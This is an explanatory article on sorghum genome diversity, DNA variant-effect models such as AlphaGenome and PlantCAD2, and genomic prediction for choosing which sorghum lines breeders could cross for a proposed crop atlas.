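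The team then used 6,533 diagnostic k-mers to classify the whole panel. The version with the deletion was the most common one in kafir sorghums (61%), the version with the RNA change in durra (89%), guinea (83%) and bicolor (60%), and the version with the insertion in caudatum (68%).

This supports several domestications, since a single origin would not easily explain three such different versions. But each group of farmers may not have started independently, because people could have carried the idea of growing sorghum, or the plants themselves, into areas where the crop then crossed with local wild sorghum. None of the versions is confined to one type, so some mixing has certainly happened since.

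Farmers have also moved sorghum over long distances. Among 433 African and southern Arabian plants with known collection sites, those from drought-prone places were genetically more alike across large distances than those from wetter places. The plants from drought-prone places also shared more of the long DNA segments that suggest recent selection. A breeder in one dry region may therefore find useful drought alleles in sorghum from another, although similar DNA alone doesn't prove that an allele helps.

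### A gene cluster and a leaf poison

The most direct test of the pangenome's value for breeding concerned dhurrin, a compound in sorghum leaves that releases cyanide when insects chew them and may also help the plant avoid drying out. Morris's team measured dhurrin in seedlings of 175 lines and ran a genome-wide association study, which tested nearly nine million variants one by one to see whether plants that carried them had different dhurrin levels.

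One of the strongest signals came from a stretch of about 175,000 DNA letters on chromosome 1, where five genes for making and transporting dhurrin sit close together. Biologists already knew what these genes do, so finding them is a good sign that the method works. But 191 variants in the stretch were significant, and plants tend to inherit them in blocks, so researchers can't tell from the statistics which ones change the amount of dhurrin. Most lie between genes, where a variant may affect how active a gene is without changing its protein. Models that predict variant effects are meant to pick out the variants that matter.

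The team also compared the whole stretch across the 33 assembled genomes. All fell into four groups except IRAT204, which seemed to be a mixture of two of them. A plant's group explained 3% more of the variation in dhurrin than the best single variant did, which the team describes as a 15% better fit. If both figures refer to the same measure, the best variant explained about 20% of the variation and the group about 23%, a modest gain that leaves most of the variation unexplained.

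Plants with the two high-dhurrin versions tended to come from drier places, as one would expect if dhurrin helps against drought. However, plants from the same dry region also share ancestry, and the test did not account for this. The team measured dhurrin in the greenhouse, with only one replicate, and did not test whether high-dhurrin seedlings grow into plants that yield more in a dry field. The amount of dhurrin in seedlings also did not correlate with how much cyanide their leaves could release, so it is a poor guide to insect defence.

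### Google and the rice genomes

Google has worked on crop DNA before. In 2018 it published DeepVariant, a variant caller that uses the kind of neural network used to recognise images. The network takes the reads stacked up over a position and predicts which letters the plant or person has there. Google developed it on human DNA, and in 2019 used it to reanalyse 3,024 rice varieties from 89 countries. The International Rice Research Institute and the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences had originally sequenced the varieties with the sequencing institute BGI, using seed from their own genebanks (CGIAR, *Google Blog*, 2019).

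The original analysis, *The 3,000 rice genomes project* (2014), used an average depth of 14 and found about 18.9 million single-letter variants. In a blog post republished by AgroPages, Google reported variants at about 74 million positions. The totals are not directly comparable, because Google's includes small insertions and deletions and the two teams may have filtered their results differently. Google said that DeepVariant found more variants than the usual software, with a similar or lower error rate, but called this result preliminary.

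The rice project also shows that a better variant caller can't fix the problems of relying on a single reference genome. Google aligned all the reads to the genome of one Japanese variety, Nipponbare. It found a region of chromosome 5 with many false variants, which it attributed partly to repeats near the centre of the chromosome. In the original project, 7.5% of reads had not aligned to the reference at all. Some of these were probably contamination or poor-quality reads, but others may have come from genes that Nipponbare lacks.

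Newer tools deal with some of these problems. NVIDIA cites a paper in which a pangenome-based version of DeepVariant reduced errors by up to 25.5%. Google's DeepPolisher corrects wrong letters in assembled genomes and has helped improve the human pangenome (Shafin and Carroll, 2025, *Highly accurate genome polishing with DeepPolisher*). Google has not said whether it will use either tool for sorghum.

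### What breeders can already look up

Much of the existing sorghum data is on SorghumBase, a free website funded by the US Department of Agriculture. *SorghumBase* (Gladman, Olson and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's ninth release, which has 88 sorghum genomes and more than 100 million variants mapped to two of them. About 13 million of the variants are mutations that researchers induced with chemicals. Another 41 million have permanent identifiers, so that a breeder can recognise the same variant in different studies and genomes.

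A breeder might look up *MSD2*, a gene involved in flower development, in SorghumBase. When this gene stops working, flowers that are normally sterile become fertile, and the head can set more seed. SorghumBase lists plants with variants that probably disable the gene, and links to the collections that supply their seed. A breeder can also enter a line and see which of its genes are probably disabled. Other pages show where in the plant a gene is active and which traits earlier studies have linked to nearby DNA.

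The site also lets users report genes that look wrong. They have flagged 949 of the 9,585 BTx623 genes examined so far, or about 10%. The examined genes may not be typical of the genome, but the reports are a warning that even the best-studied sorghum has uncertain gene models.

A tenth release in February 2026 added 31 of the genomes from Morris's project. SorghumBase's *Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026) also announces a test that will read about 100,000 selected positions in the genome, starting with some 2,900 accessions. The test is much cheaper than sequencing whole genomes, but it can only find variants its designers included.

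Many researchers link DNA to traits using the Sorghum Association Panel, a standard set of about 400 lines. Because different teams grow the same lines, they can combine their measurements. *Sorghum Association Panel whole-genome sequencing establishes cornerstone resource for dissecting genomic diversity* reports 43,983,694 variants from 400 of these lines, sequenced at an average depth of 38. About 38 million are single-letter variants, 5 million are small insertions or deletions, and 170,000 are differences in the number of copies of a segment. Morris's team kept fewer single-letter variants from 1,984 lines, probably in large part because it used stricter filters. The number of variants in a database is therefore a poor measure of the diversity it covers.

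### What a new atlas would have to add

The most obvious addition would be more of ICRISAT's own landraces. Morris's panel combined ten existing sets of plants, many of them from the US national collection, and only 737 of the 1,984 are classed as landraces. ICRISAT has tens of thousands. Sequencing a few thousand more would reveal many new single-letter variants, but finding new genes and large rearrangements would also require assembling complete genomes for the more unusual landraces.

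The atlas would also need to connect DNA to seed that a breeder can order. SorghumBase's ordering links lead to the US genebank and a collection of mutants. Similar links to ICRISAT's accessions would help, if the seed supplied matches the sequenced plant.

There is a bigger gap in trait data. Morris's team grew 255 accessions in the field, in Missouri and South Carolina, and recorded traits such as flowering date, height and total plant weight. Those results may not hold in Maharashtra or Mali, where day length, soil and rainfall are different. If the atlas adds only sequences, breeders will learn more about how sorghums differ but not which differences are useful.

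Google has promised a tool for ranking pairs of parents, but Gladman and colleagues describe no such tool. SorghumBase can help a breeder who already has a gene or a line in mind. To suggest a cross, the atlas would have to estimate the effects of many variants at once, including the millions that lie outside genes.

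## How can machine learning predict what a DNA difference does in a plant?

The atlas partners have not named the model they will use. In its blog post, as Aryan quotes it, Google promises an "AI-supported genetic catalogue" but does not describe the AI. Google DeepMind has a model that predicts the effects of DNA variants in people, and other groups have built several for plants. Published tests of these models give some idea of what the atlas could do.

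In the dhurrin study, statistics could not distinguish between 191 candidate variants, which shows why breeders might want such a model. Some of these variants may be in regulatory DNA, which does not code for protein but affects when, where and how strongly genes are active. A model that has learned from the rest of the genome how regulatory DNA works might narrow them down.

### Two ways to score a variant

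A sequence-to-function model takes a stretch of DNA and predicts what a laboratory would measure there, such as how much RNA a gene produces in a leaf. Researchers train the model on real measurements from many places in the genome, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions come close to the measurements. They then test it on parts of the genome that they kept out of training.

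To score a variant, they run the model on the original sequence and again with one letter changed, and take the difference. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* uses this formula for gene activity:

S = log(altered + 0.001) − log(original + 0.001)

"Altered" and "original" are the predicted amounts of RNA, averaged over the parts of the gene that end up in the finished RNA. The 0.001 avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a gene is silent.

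Suppose a model predicts 20 units of RNA in the leaf for the original sequence and 15 for the altered one. The leaf score is log(15.001) − log(20.001), or about −0.29, which is a 25% fall. If the model predicts 8 units in the root for both sequences, the root score is 0. Together, the scores give the variant's predicted strength and where in the plant it acts.

A DNA language model needs no laboratory measurements. It learns from genome sequences alone, by guessing hidden letters from the letters around them or by guessing which letter comes next. After training, it gives a probability for each of the four letters at any position, and the score of a variant is

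log[P(altered letter) / P(original letter)].

Suppose the model gives the original letter, G, a probability of 0.90 at one position, and T a probability of 0.02. Changing G to T scores log(0.02/0.90), or about −3.8. At another position, the original A has a probability of 0.30 and C has 0.25, so changing A to C scores only −0.18. The first score is much lower because T is far less likely than G at that position, while C is almost as likely as A.

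Mutations happen all over the genome, but natural selection removes many of the harmful ones, so the letters that matter tend to stay the same in related species. A language model trained on many species learns to assign those letters a high probability, so a low probability for a mutation suggests that it may be harmful.

Transposable elements are stretches of DNA repeated in so many near-identical copies that a model can become very good at predicting them and learn little else. *Decoding nature's grammar with DNA language models* points out this risk. It would be serious in sorghum, whose DNA consists mostly of these elements. Developers deal with it by training mainly on DNA near genes or by giving repeats less weight.

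Breeders may also want a variant that a language model scores badly. The mutations that stop sorghum from scattering its seed damage a gene that is useful to wild grasses, and mutations in *LGS1* protect the crop against *Striga*. A language model might well score all of these as harmful. A sequence-to-function model only predicts a measurement, so someone still has to work out whether, for example, less RNA from a particular gene is good for the crop.

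### AlphaGenome and its atlas

Google DeepMind trained its sequence-to-function model, AlphaGenome, on human and mouse data (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). It takes a million letters of DNA at a time and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements for humans or 1,128 for mice. Each set covers one kind of measurement in one tissue or cell type. The 11 kinds include how active genes are, how cells cut and rejoin their RNA, which DNA is open to proteins, which proteins bind to the DNA, and how it folds.

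Avsec's team first trained a group of models on the laboratory measurements, then trained a single "student" model to reproduce those models' predictions, including for sequences with random mutations. When trained without these mutations, the student was worse at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity. The finished model scores a variant in less than a second on one high-end chip.

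AlphaGenome matched or beat the best other model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variant effects. One test used human variants that earlier studies had linked to gene activity. The correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.49 for AlphaGenome and 0.39 for Borzoi, an earlier model. When the team kept only predictions strong enough to get the direction of the effect right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and Borzoi 19%, so more than half still had no prediction that reliable.

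In September 2026 Google released the AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains the AlphaGenome model's predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Researchers can look up a variant without running the model. Each variant also has a single impact score that combines AlphaGenome's predictions with those of AlphaMissense, a model for changes to proteins. The dataset takes up a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

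One early use of it would be interesting to try in sorghum. Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter took DNA data from more than 54,000 people and grouped rare variants by their predicted effects, which let him detect 22% more associations with variants outside protein-coding DNA. Sorghum researchers also have trouble with rare variants, because each appears in too few plants for them to measure its effect separately. They could test several rare variants together if the variants seem to affect the same gene in the same way. But they would have far fewer plants than Hawkes had people, so they might gain less.

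### The same thing for sorghum

A complete genome of the sorghum line E048, described in *A comprehensive omics resource and genetic tools for functional genomics research*, has 729.46 million letters. Each could change to any of three others, which gives

729.46 million × 3 ≈ 2.19 billion

possible single-letter changes, about a quarter of the human number. At the same level of detail as the human atlas, the predictions would fill about a quarter of a petabyte. At one second per variant, the calculation would take a single chip 69 years, or a thousand chips 25 days. Google could easily afford that.

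A sorghum atlas may not need to cover every possible single-letter change, since breeders can only use variants that some plant carries. The 36 million single-letter variants that Morris and colleagues kept from their panel are about 1.6% of all possible ones. Precomputing the rest would let anyone who sequences another landrace look up its new variants at once. Even a complete list of single-letter changes would leave out missing genes, inversions and long insertions, some of which matter a great deal in sorghum. It would also describe each change in the context of one reference genome, and the same change could have a different effect in a landrace whose nearby DNA differs.

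The model is the harder problem, because AlphaGenome's outputs are for human and mouse tissues, with none for a leaf, a root or a sorghum head. It has also learned how human and mouse proteins recognise DNA, while plants have many regulatory proteins of their own, such as the AP2/ERF family, which is widespread in flowering plants and absent from humans.

Even a model trained on one plant can predict poorly in another. Zhai, Gokaslan and colleagues (2026), in *PlantCAD2*, trained a model to predict which genes are active in *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that plant biologists use as a test species, then tested it on maize. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.786 in *Arabidopsis* and 0.631 in maize. Humans are far more distantly related to sorghum than *Arabidopsis* is to maize.

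Google DeepMind could keep AlphaGenome's general design and retrain it on plant data. The new model would need measurements of gene activity and open DNA, ideally from several sorghum tissues. Some of the RNA data already exist, including the 685 samples that Morris's team sequenced and an E048 dataset covering 13 tissues. A model meant to help with drought should also be trained on data from plants that were short of water, because many genes respond to stress.

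A plant model might not need all 11 kinds of measurement used to train AlphaGenome. When Avsec's team added them to the training step by step, measurements of gene activity and open DNA brought most of the improvement in predicting variant effects, and later additions brought less. If this also holds for plants, a fairly small set of laboratory methods applied to many tissues would be a sensible start.

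### Models trained on plants

AgroNT, from the London company InstaDeep, is a DNA language model trained on 48 plant species, most of them crops. *A large language foundational model for edible plant genomes* reports that AgroNT's developers used it to predict the effects of more than 10 million mutations in cassava and published the results. These predictions are the closest crop equivalent to the AlphaGenome Atlas so far, though a complete set for sorghum would be more than 200 times as large. AgroNT reads DNA in short blocks of letters, which makes it awkward to use for scoring single letters in the way described above.

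PlantCaduceus reads DNA one letter at a time and was trained on only 16 flowering plants. After some extra training on *Arabidopsis*, it was 7.23 times as good as the best earlier language model at finding where maize genes start coding for protein, according to *Cross-species modeling of plant genomes at single-nucleotide resolution*. It was 1.45 times as good at finding one kind of splice site, where the cell cuts RNA.

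The model has also helped identify which mutation causes an association signal, a problem the dhurrin study did not solve. Zhai (2024) combined the model's scores with an association study and identified one mutation in the region of *Su1*, a maize gene known from sweet corn, as the cause of the signal. However, that mutation changes a protein, while most of the dhurrin candidates lie between genes, where language models are usually less accurate.

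PlantCAD2, the successor, learned from the DNA of 65 flowering plants and takes in 8,192 letters at a time, up from 512. Its largest version has nearly 700 million parameters. During training, repeated DNA counted a tenth as much as other DNA. Zhai and colleagues compared it with several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a language model trained on genomes from across the tree of life. They did not use the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters.

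For one test, on sorghum itself, the team aligned 34 related grass genomes to the sorghum reference and picked out conserved positions, where nearly all the grasses have the same letter, and variable positions, where fewer than half do. The models then had to distinguish the two using only the sorghum sequence. The score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a random conserved position above a random variable one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the maize tests, the team hid a short signal in the DNA from each model and counted how often the model restored it exactly.

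| Test | PlantCAD2 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved or variable positions, sorghum | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Conserved or variable positions in grass genes, excluding start signals | 0.713 | 0.822 |
| Hidden start signals restored, maize | 66% | 45% |
| Hidden stop signals restored, maize | 41% | 26% |
| Hidden splice donor sites restored, maize | 91% | 74% |

PlantCAD2 beat Evo 2 in 10 of 12 tests with about a tenth of the parameters. But in the sorghum test, it still ranked a pair of positions in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. The conservation labels used to score it are also imperfect, because plant genomes are hard to align outside genes. Above all, a conserved position doesn't necessarily affect yield or drought resistance.

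Zhai's team gives two reasons for Evo 2's weaker results. Evo 2 predicts the next letter, so it uses only the DNA on one side, and it was trained on so many kinds of organisms that it may have learned less about plants. PlantCAD's experimental *MarinDNA exp472* models could help separate these explanations, because they also predict the next letter but were trained only on the 65 plant genomes.

A language model would need less computing time than AlphaGenome to cover the whole genome, because each of its predictions covers all three possible changes at a position. At the speed Zhai and colleagues report, one chip would take about six years to score every position in sorghum with the largest PlantCAD2 model, compared with up to 69 years with AlphaGenome.

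Sequence-to-function models for plants have also improved. *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale* (Boshar, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes InstaDeep's Nucleotide Transformer v3, which combines the two approaches. The model first learned to fill in hidden letters in genomes from more than 128,000 species, then to predict nearly 16,000 sets of measurements and gene annotations from 24 animals and plants. The training data included laboratory measurements from six plant species, among them maize and rice.

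In maize, the new model explained 75% of the variation in activity between genes, while AgroNT explained 54%. A version with the same 6,000-letter input as AgroNT, trained only on raw genomes before the team fitted it to this task, explained 66%, which accounts for more than half of the gain. Extending the input to 32,000 letters raised this to 70%, and training on measurements from many species before the fitting added the last five percentage points.

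Boshar's team also compared models that were first trained on raw genomes with models that were not. This initial training helped a lot with finding genes but only modestly with predicting laboratory measurements. This suggests that sequencing thousands more accessions for the atlas would not make up for a lack of measurements.

Zhai and colleagues found that Nucleotide Transformer v3 did worse than PlantCAD2 on all 12 of their tests when neither model had extra training. The two results are compatible. A specialised language model seems to be better at identifying which plant DNA matters, while a model trained on measurements is better at predicting how active a gene is.

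Other groups have adapted designs first made for human DNA. *Precise engineering of gene expression by editing plasticity* trains a version of Basenji2, an older model for human DNA, on four plant species including maize, and uses it to map regulatory DNA across the maize genome. *In silico prediction of variant effects*, a review for plant breeders, cites a comparison in maize in which transformers, the type of network used in most recent models, did not always outperform simpler networks. Large networks need a lot of data, which is scarce for crops.

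### Regulatory DNA far from its gene

Regulatory DNA can be far from the gene it controls. In maize, one stretch is about 70,000 letters from the gene it affects, *tb1*, which controls branching. Another, *Vgt1*, affects flowering and is about 60,000 letters from its target. Both distances are far beyond PlantCAD2's window. The tests in *PlantBiMoE* (2025), which introduces another plant language model, use inputs of at most 6,000 letters, which are too short to test whether a model handles such cases.

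Giving a model more of the surrounding DNA helps even at shorter distances. When Zhai's team extended the input of a small PlantCAD2 model from 600 to 4,600 letters, its score for finding open DNA in maize rose from 0.587 to 0.711, where 1 is perfect.

AlphaGenome and Nucleotide Transformer v3 can both take a million letters of DNA as input, but they may not use all of it well. Avsec and colleagues list regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from its gene as an unsolved problem. Sorghum's genome is about a third the size of maize's, so its regulatory DNA may often be closer to the genes. But flowering time is one of the main obstacles to crossing tropical and temperate sorghum, and a model that misses a distant regulatory variant like *Vgt1* would be little help in predicting it.

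### Measuring promoters directly

Researchers can also test regulatory DNA without a model. In a reporter assay, they put a short piece of DNA, such as a promoter (the stretch where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA), next to a reporter gene, whose output is easy to measure. They put both into living cells and measure the output. If they repeat this with one DNA letter changed, the difference in output is the effect of that change. By labelling each piece with its own short DNA tag, they can test thousands in one experiment.

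These assays avoid the problem of variants that plants inherit together, because everything except the chosen letter stays the same. This makes them useful for training and testing models. The tests of AgroNT included predicting the strength of plant promoters. In a benchmark of such assays on human DNA, AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, and 0.65 when the team combined several of its outputs and fitted them to the task.

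A reporter assay shows what a piece of DNA can do, but this may differ from what it does in the plant, because the assay tests a short piece without its usual surroundings, including any distant regulatory DNA. A result from leaf cells may also not apply to roots or developing grain. Still, testing a few thousand sorghum variants this way would be a cheap check on the atlas before breeders spend years on crosses that rely on it. The partners have not said whether they plan such a test.

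### Can the models tell one individual from another?

Most of the results so far compare different genes or different places in one genome. A breeder needs to compare the same gene in different plants, which is much harder.

An invented example shows how a model can predict differences between genes well but differences between lines badly. In line 1, gene A produces 100 units of RNA and gene B produces 5. In line 2, they produce 120 and 4. A model predicts 110 and 4 for line 1, and 105 and 5 for line 2. Its correlation across genes will be excellent because it correctly predicts that A is far more active than B in both lines. But it predicts that A is more active in line 1 and B is more active in line 2, when the reverse is true. A breeder who used these predictions to choose between the lines would choose wrongly for both genes.

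Two studies in 2023 found that this happens with real data. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 421 people whose DNA and gene activity were both known. The researchers chose 3,259 genes whose activity was linked to nearby variants, so that there was a genetic effect to predict. They inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence and ran the models on the result.

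Enformer, a predecessor of AlphaGenome, had an average correlation of 0.55 across genes within a person. For the same gene across people, the average correlation was close to zero for all four models. One model might also predict higher activity where another predicted lower. The models agreed better on which genes had important variants.

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, found much the same in brain samples from 839 people. Sasse and several of the others worked at the University of Washington, an atlas partner, though not necessarily in the group taking part. For one gene, *DDX11*, Enformer picked out the variant that other evidence had identified as the cause, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with measured activity. Across 6,825 genes, however, the average correlation was 0.01. Enformer's predictions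 were significantly correlated with the measurements for 598 genes, but for 195 of these the correlation was negative.

The team compared Enformer with PrediXcan, a much simpler method that fits a separate equation for each gene, using data from people whose gene activity is known. Of 1,570 genes, PrediXcan made significant predictions for 921 and Enformer for 162. None of PrediXcan's significant predictions had the wrong direction. But PrediXcan can't predict the effect of a variant that was missing from its training data, whereas Enformer can score any sequence.

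The likely cause is that Enformer was trained on a single reference genome, which contains thousands of different genes but not two versions of the same gene with different activity. When Sasse's team looked more closely at 256 genes, they found that five or fewer variants determined the prediction for 85% of them, so a mistake about the direction of one variant's effect can reverse the prediction for the whole gene.

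### Newer models

Avsec and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome on individual people's genomes, a task they call a known weakness of such models. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* reports a later test by other researchers, in which AlphaGenome predicted direction considerably better than Enformer, with an odds ratio of 3.0. If this ratio compares the two models' odds of being right, it would match an improvement from 50% to 75% correct, for example.

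Another approach is to train models on many individuals. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) did this with Variformer in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*. Biohub's *Genomics research for all* describes a similarly named model, VariantFormer, trained on 21,000 samples from 2,330 donors. *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models* describes an attempt to get the same result with data from only a few people, which would suit a crop with a small research budget.

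Training on individuals has helped only somewhat so far. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* finds that it improves predictions for new people when the model was trained on the same gene in other people. For genes left out of the training, models built on Evo 2 or AlphaGenome still could not predict the differences between people. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* suggests this is because the gains came mostly from learning which variants go with higher or lower activity, and much less from learning general rules about how regulatory DNA works.

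The new models have therefore become more like PrediXcan. This is useful, but it loses part of the appeal of sequence models, which *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* describes as the ability to account for rare or completely new variants. That loss matters to breeders because genebanks contain many rare variants, while ordinary statistics often work well for common ones.

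### Tests in crops

Crop researchers have only begun to study the same question. Zhai and colleagues tested models trained on gene activity in 15 grasses of the tribe that includes sorghum and maize, using 26 maize lines with complete genomes. Across genes, the largest PlantCAD2 did well, with a correlation of 0.633 between predicted and measured activity in leaves. When the team compared each gene with its counterparts in the other lines, the median correlation was only 0.140 for the smallest PlantCAD2, compared with 0.112 for a basic neural network without language-model training.

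Even a perfect model would score below 1 on this test, because some of the variation between lines is measurement noise and some comes from distant genes outside the model's input. Still, 0.140 is very low. A breeder who used these predictions to decide which of two maize lines has the more active version of a gene would do only a little better than chance.

*A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* compares the predictions of a model for rapeseed and *Arabidopsis* with measurements across different plant strains. The model's errors were larger for genes that seem to depend on distant DNA or on chemical marks that the sequence doesn't show. In a study reviewed in *Predicting Gene Expression Responses to Cold in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Giri and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the DNA around each gene in many maize plants. It predicted differences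 within the population more accurately than a model that used variants from the whole genome. This fits the human results, where learning from many individuals also helped.

None of these studies tested differences between sorghum lines. A proper test would require measuring gene activity in a few hundred sequenced lines, preferably in more than one tissue. Sorghum has an advantage over humans because its inbred lines breed true, so a laboratory can grow the same genotype repeatedly, average out much of the noise, and compare genetically identical plants with and without enough water. The lines in Morris's panel already have sequenced genomes, so most of the new work would be growing the plants and sequencing their RNA. If the atlas partners did this, they could find out how often their model predicts the right direction of change in gene activity before anyone uses it to choose parents for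 breeding.

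## How would the atlas help a breeder choose which plants to cross?

Sequence models can't yet reliably predict which of two plants has the more active version of a gene. Breeders have an older method, genomic prediction, which estimates a plant's traits from its genotype using a model fitted to plants already grown and measured. It doesn't require knowing how a variant works. Google has not said how the atlas will rank possible crosses, but genomic prediction will very likely play a part.

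With the method, an atlas could rank accessions that nobody has tested in the field, then estimate the traits of a particular pair's offspring.

### From measured plants to unmeasured ones

The usual model is

y = Xb + e.

Here y is the list of measured values, such as how far each line's yield is from the average. X is a table with a row for each line and a column for each marker, which is a variant that researchers have read in all the lines. b is the list of marker effects to be estimated, and e is the part of y that the markers don't explain, such as the effect of soil differences between plots.

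The difficulty is that there are far more markers than plants. Charles, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotyping replication strongly influences genomic predictive ability in sweet sorghum*, had 28,785 markers for 250 lines of sweet sorghum. Countless sets of marker effects would fit so few plants perfectly, noise included, and most of them would predict new plants badly. Researchers therefore use shrinkage, which means choosing the effects that make

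(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared marker effects)

as small as possible. The larger λ is, the closer the effects are to zero. Noisier measurements call for a larger λ.

An invented example with three markers shows the steps. Four inbred lines have these genotypes and yields, where +1 means that a line has two copies of one allele and −1 means that it has two copies of the other:

| Line | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Yield (t/ha) |
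|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3.1 |

The average yield is 4.0. Lines with +1 at marker 1 average 4.5 and the others average 3.5, so the effect of marker 1 is half the difference, or 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for marker 2 and −0.1 for marker 3. In a balanced example like this, shrinkage multiplies each effect by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of lines. With four lines and a λ of 1, that is 4/5, and the effects become 0.40, 0.24 and −0.08.

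Now suppose a genebank has a fifth line that nobody has grown, with +1, +1 and −1. Its predicted yield is

4.0 + 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 4.72 t/ha.

The model predicts 4.56 for line 1, the best of the measured lines. The untested line's predicted value is higher because it has the better allele at all three markers.

A marker can help predict yield even if it doesn't affect yield itself, as long as plants usually inherit it together with a variant that does. This avoids the problem of the 191 candidate variants in the dhurrin study, because how the model divides an effect among variants that plants inherit as a block makes little difference to its predictions.

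### How accurate are the predictions?

To test a model, researchers leave some measured plants out of the fitting, predict their values, and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured values. Breeders usually call this correlation prediction accuracy, though strictly the term means the correlation with a plant's true genetic value, which nobody can observe. The correlation with field measurements is usually somewhat lower because the measurements contain noise. Useful predictions have correlations above 0, and perfect ones reach 1. If the values follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.4 puts two random plants in the right order about 63% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.8 does so about 80% of the time.

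Charles's team grew its 250 lines in Haiti in three environments that differed in planting date and water. The team fitted the model to 200 lines, predicted the other 50, and repeated this with 100 random splits. With data from one plot per line, the correlation for grain yield ranged from 0.22 to 0.40 across the environments. With four plots per line, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.54. Height was easier to predict, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.71 from four plots per line.

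Adding training lines also helped. With only 50 training lines and one plot each, the correlation for grain yield was between 0.10 and 0.24. With at least 150 lines, adding plots had a larger effect than adding lines in 9 of 12 combinations of trait and environment. However, this comparison favours extra plots, because going from one plot per line to four quadruples the fieldwork, while going from 150 lines to 200 increases it by only a third.

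Reading more of each genome may not make predictions much more accurate. Kumar, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a cost-effective, mid-density SNP array*, predicted the performance of sorghum hybrids in ten American environments, once with 34,956 markers and once with 2,421. The correlations between predicted and observed performance had the same range both times: 0.32–0.72 for grain yield and 0.74–0.88 for height. But the study used only 56 hybrids from 15 parents, and plants from so few parents share long blocks of DNA that a few markers can track. Landraces from many countries share shorter blocks, so the atlas would need more markers than an elite breeding programme does. Even so, Alagarasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic language model-based genomic prediction in plant breeding*, note that accuracy often stops improving as researchers add markers.

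### Why distant relatives are harder to predict

In durra sorghums, for example, the letter T at a marker might usually sit next to an allele that raises yield. In guinea sorghums, which have a different history, T may sit next to an allele that lowers it. A model fitted to durra would then wrongly associate T with higher yield in guinea. A landrace from a distant group may also carry useful alleles that none of the measured plants have, so the model can't estimate their effects.

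In April 2026, Johansen, Sendowski and colleagues reported a demanding test of trait prediction in sorghum in *Evolutionary-scale protein language models uncover beneficial variants*. They divided 387 lines of the Sorghum Association Panel into six genetic clusters and predicted the traits of each cluster using data from the other five. The average correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.14 for amylose, a form of starch, to 0.45 for the number of grains.

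| Test | Plants predicted | Grain yield | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | Other lines from the same breeding population | 0.39–0.54 | 0.48–0.71 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Hybrids of a parent left out of the fitting | 0.32–0.72 | 0.74–0.88 |
| Johansen and colleagues | A whole genetic cluster left out | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The tests used different plants and fields, so the rows differ in more than relatedness. *Genomic prediction of hybrid performance for agronomic traits in sorghum* (Sapkota, Boatwright and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions for hybrids closely and distantly related to the training plants, all within one set of 602 hybrids bred from two female lines and 301 male lines. When both parents of a hybrid were represented in the training data, the average accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.93. When only the female parent was represented, accuracy fell by 12–90%,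 with the largest fall for height.

Charles and colleagues saw a much smaller effect when they varied how closely the training lines were related to the ones being predicted. But all their lines came from one breeding population, and their most and least related training sets shared many lines.

The atlas could therefore be accurate on average but predict poorly for some types of sorghum. If the partners measure mostly caudatum and durra, for instance, a breeder should put less trust in its ranking of a guinea landrace.

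### Searching a genebank by prediction

Yu, Li and colleagues have already tried genomic prediction on a sorghum genebank, using 962 accessions from the US collection (*Genomic prediction contributing to a promising global strategy to turbocharge gene banks*, 2016). The accessions were biomass sorghums, grown for bioenergy, that curators had chosen using passport data, according to the team's conference abstract, *Turbo-Charging the Genebanks with Genomic Prediction*.

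The team genotyped all 962 at 340,496 markers and chose 299 to represent the full set's diversity. It grew these in several years and places and fitted the model to the results. It then predicted the traits of the other 663, planted 200 of them, and compared the predictions with the plants' actual traits.

The team kept DNA markers even if up to 80% of the accessions had no reading, and filled the gaps by imputation (Li, 2019, *Genotype and phenotype for 962 biomass sorghum accessions*).

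Iowa State University (2016) reports that predictions for the 200 planted accessions were 76% accurate for yield and 67–83% accurate for other traits, such as height. These percentages are presumably correlations (0.76 for yield), although the university also describes the yield predictions as "accurate over 70 percent of the time". A correlation of 0.76 would mean that the predictions account for about 58% of the variation in yield (0.76²). *Genomic prediction applied to high-biomass sorghum for bioenergy production* reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.78 for eight traits in earlier tests within the 299 training accessions.

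This is good evidence that a few hundred well-measured accessions can guide a search through several hundred others. It is less clear how well the result would carry over to ICRISAT's collection, because the yield measured was the weight of the whole plant, which depends heavily on height and may be easier to predict than grain yield in a drought. The training accessions were also chosen to represent the set that the team then searched, so most of the 663 will have had a fairly close relative among them.

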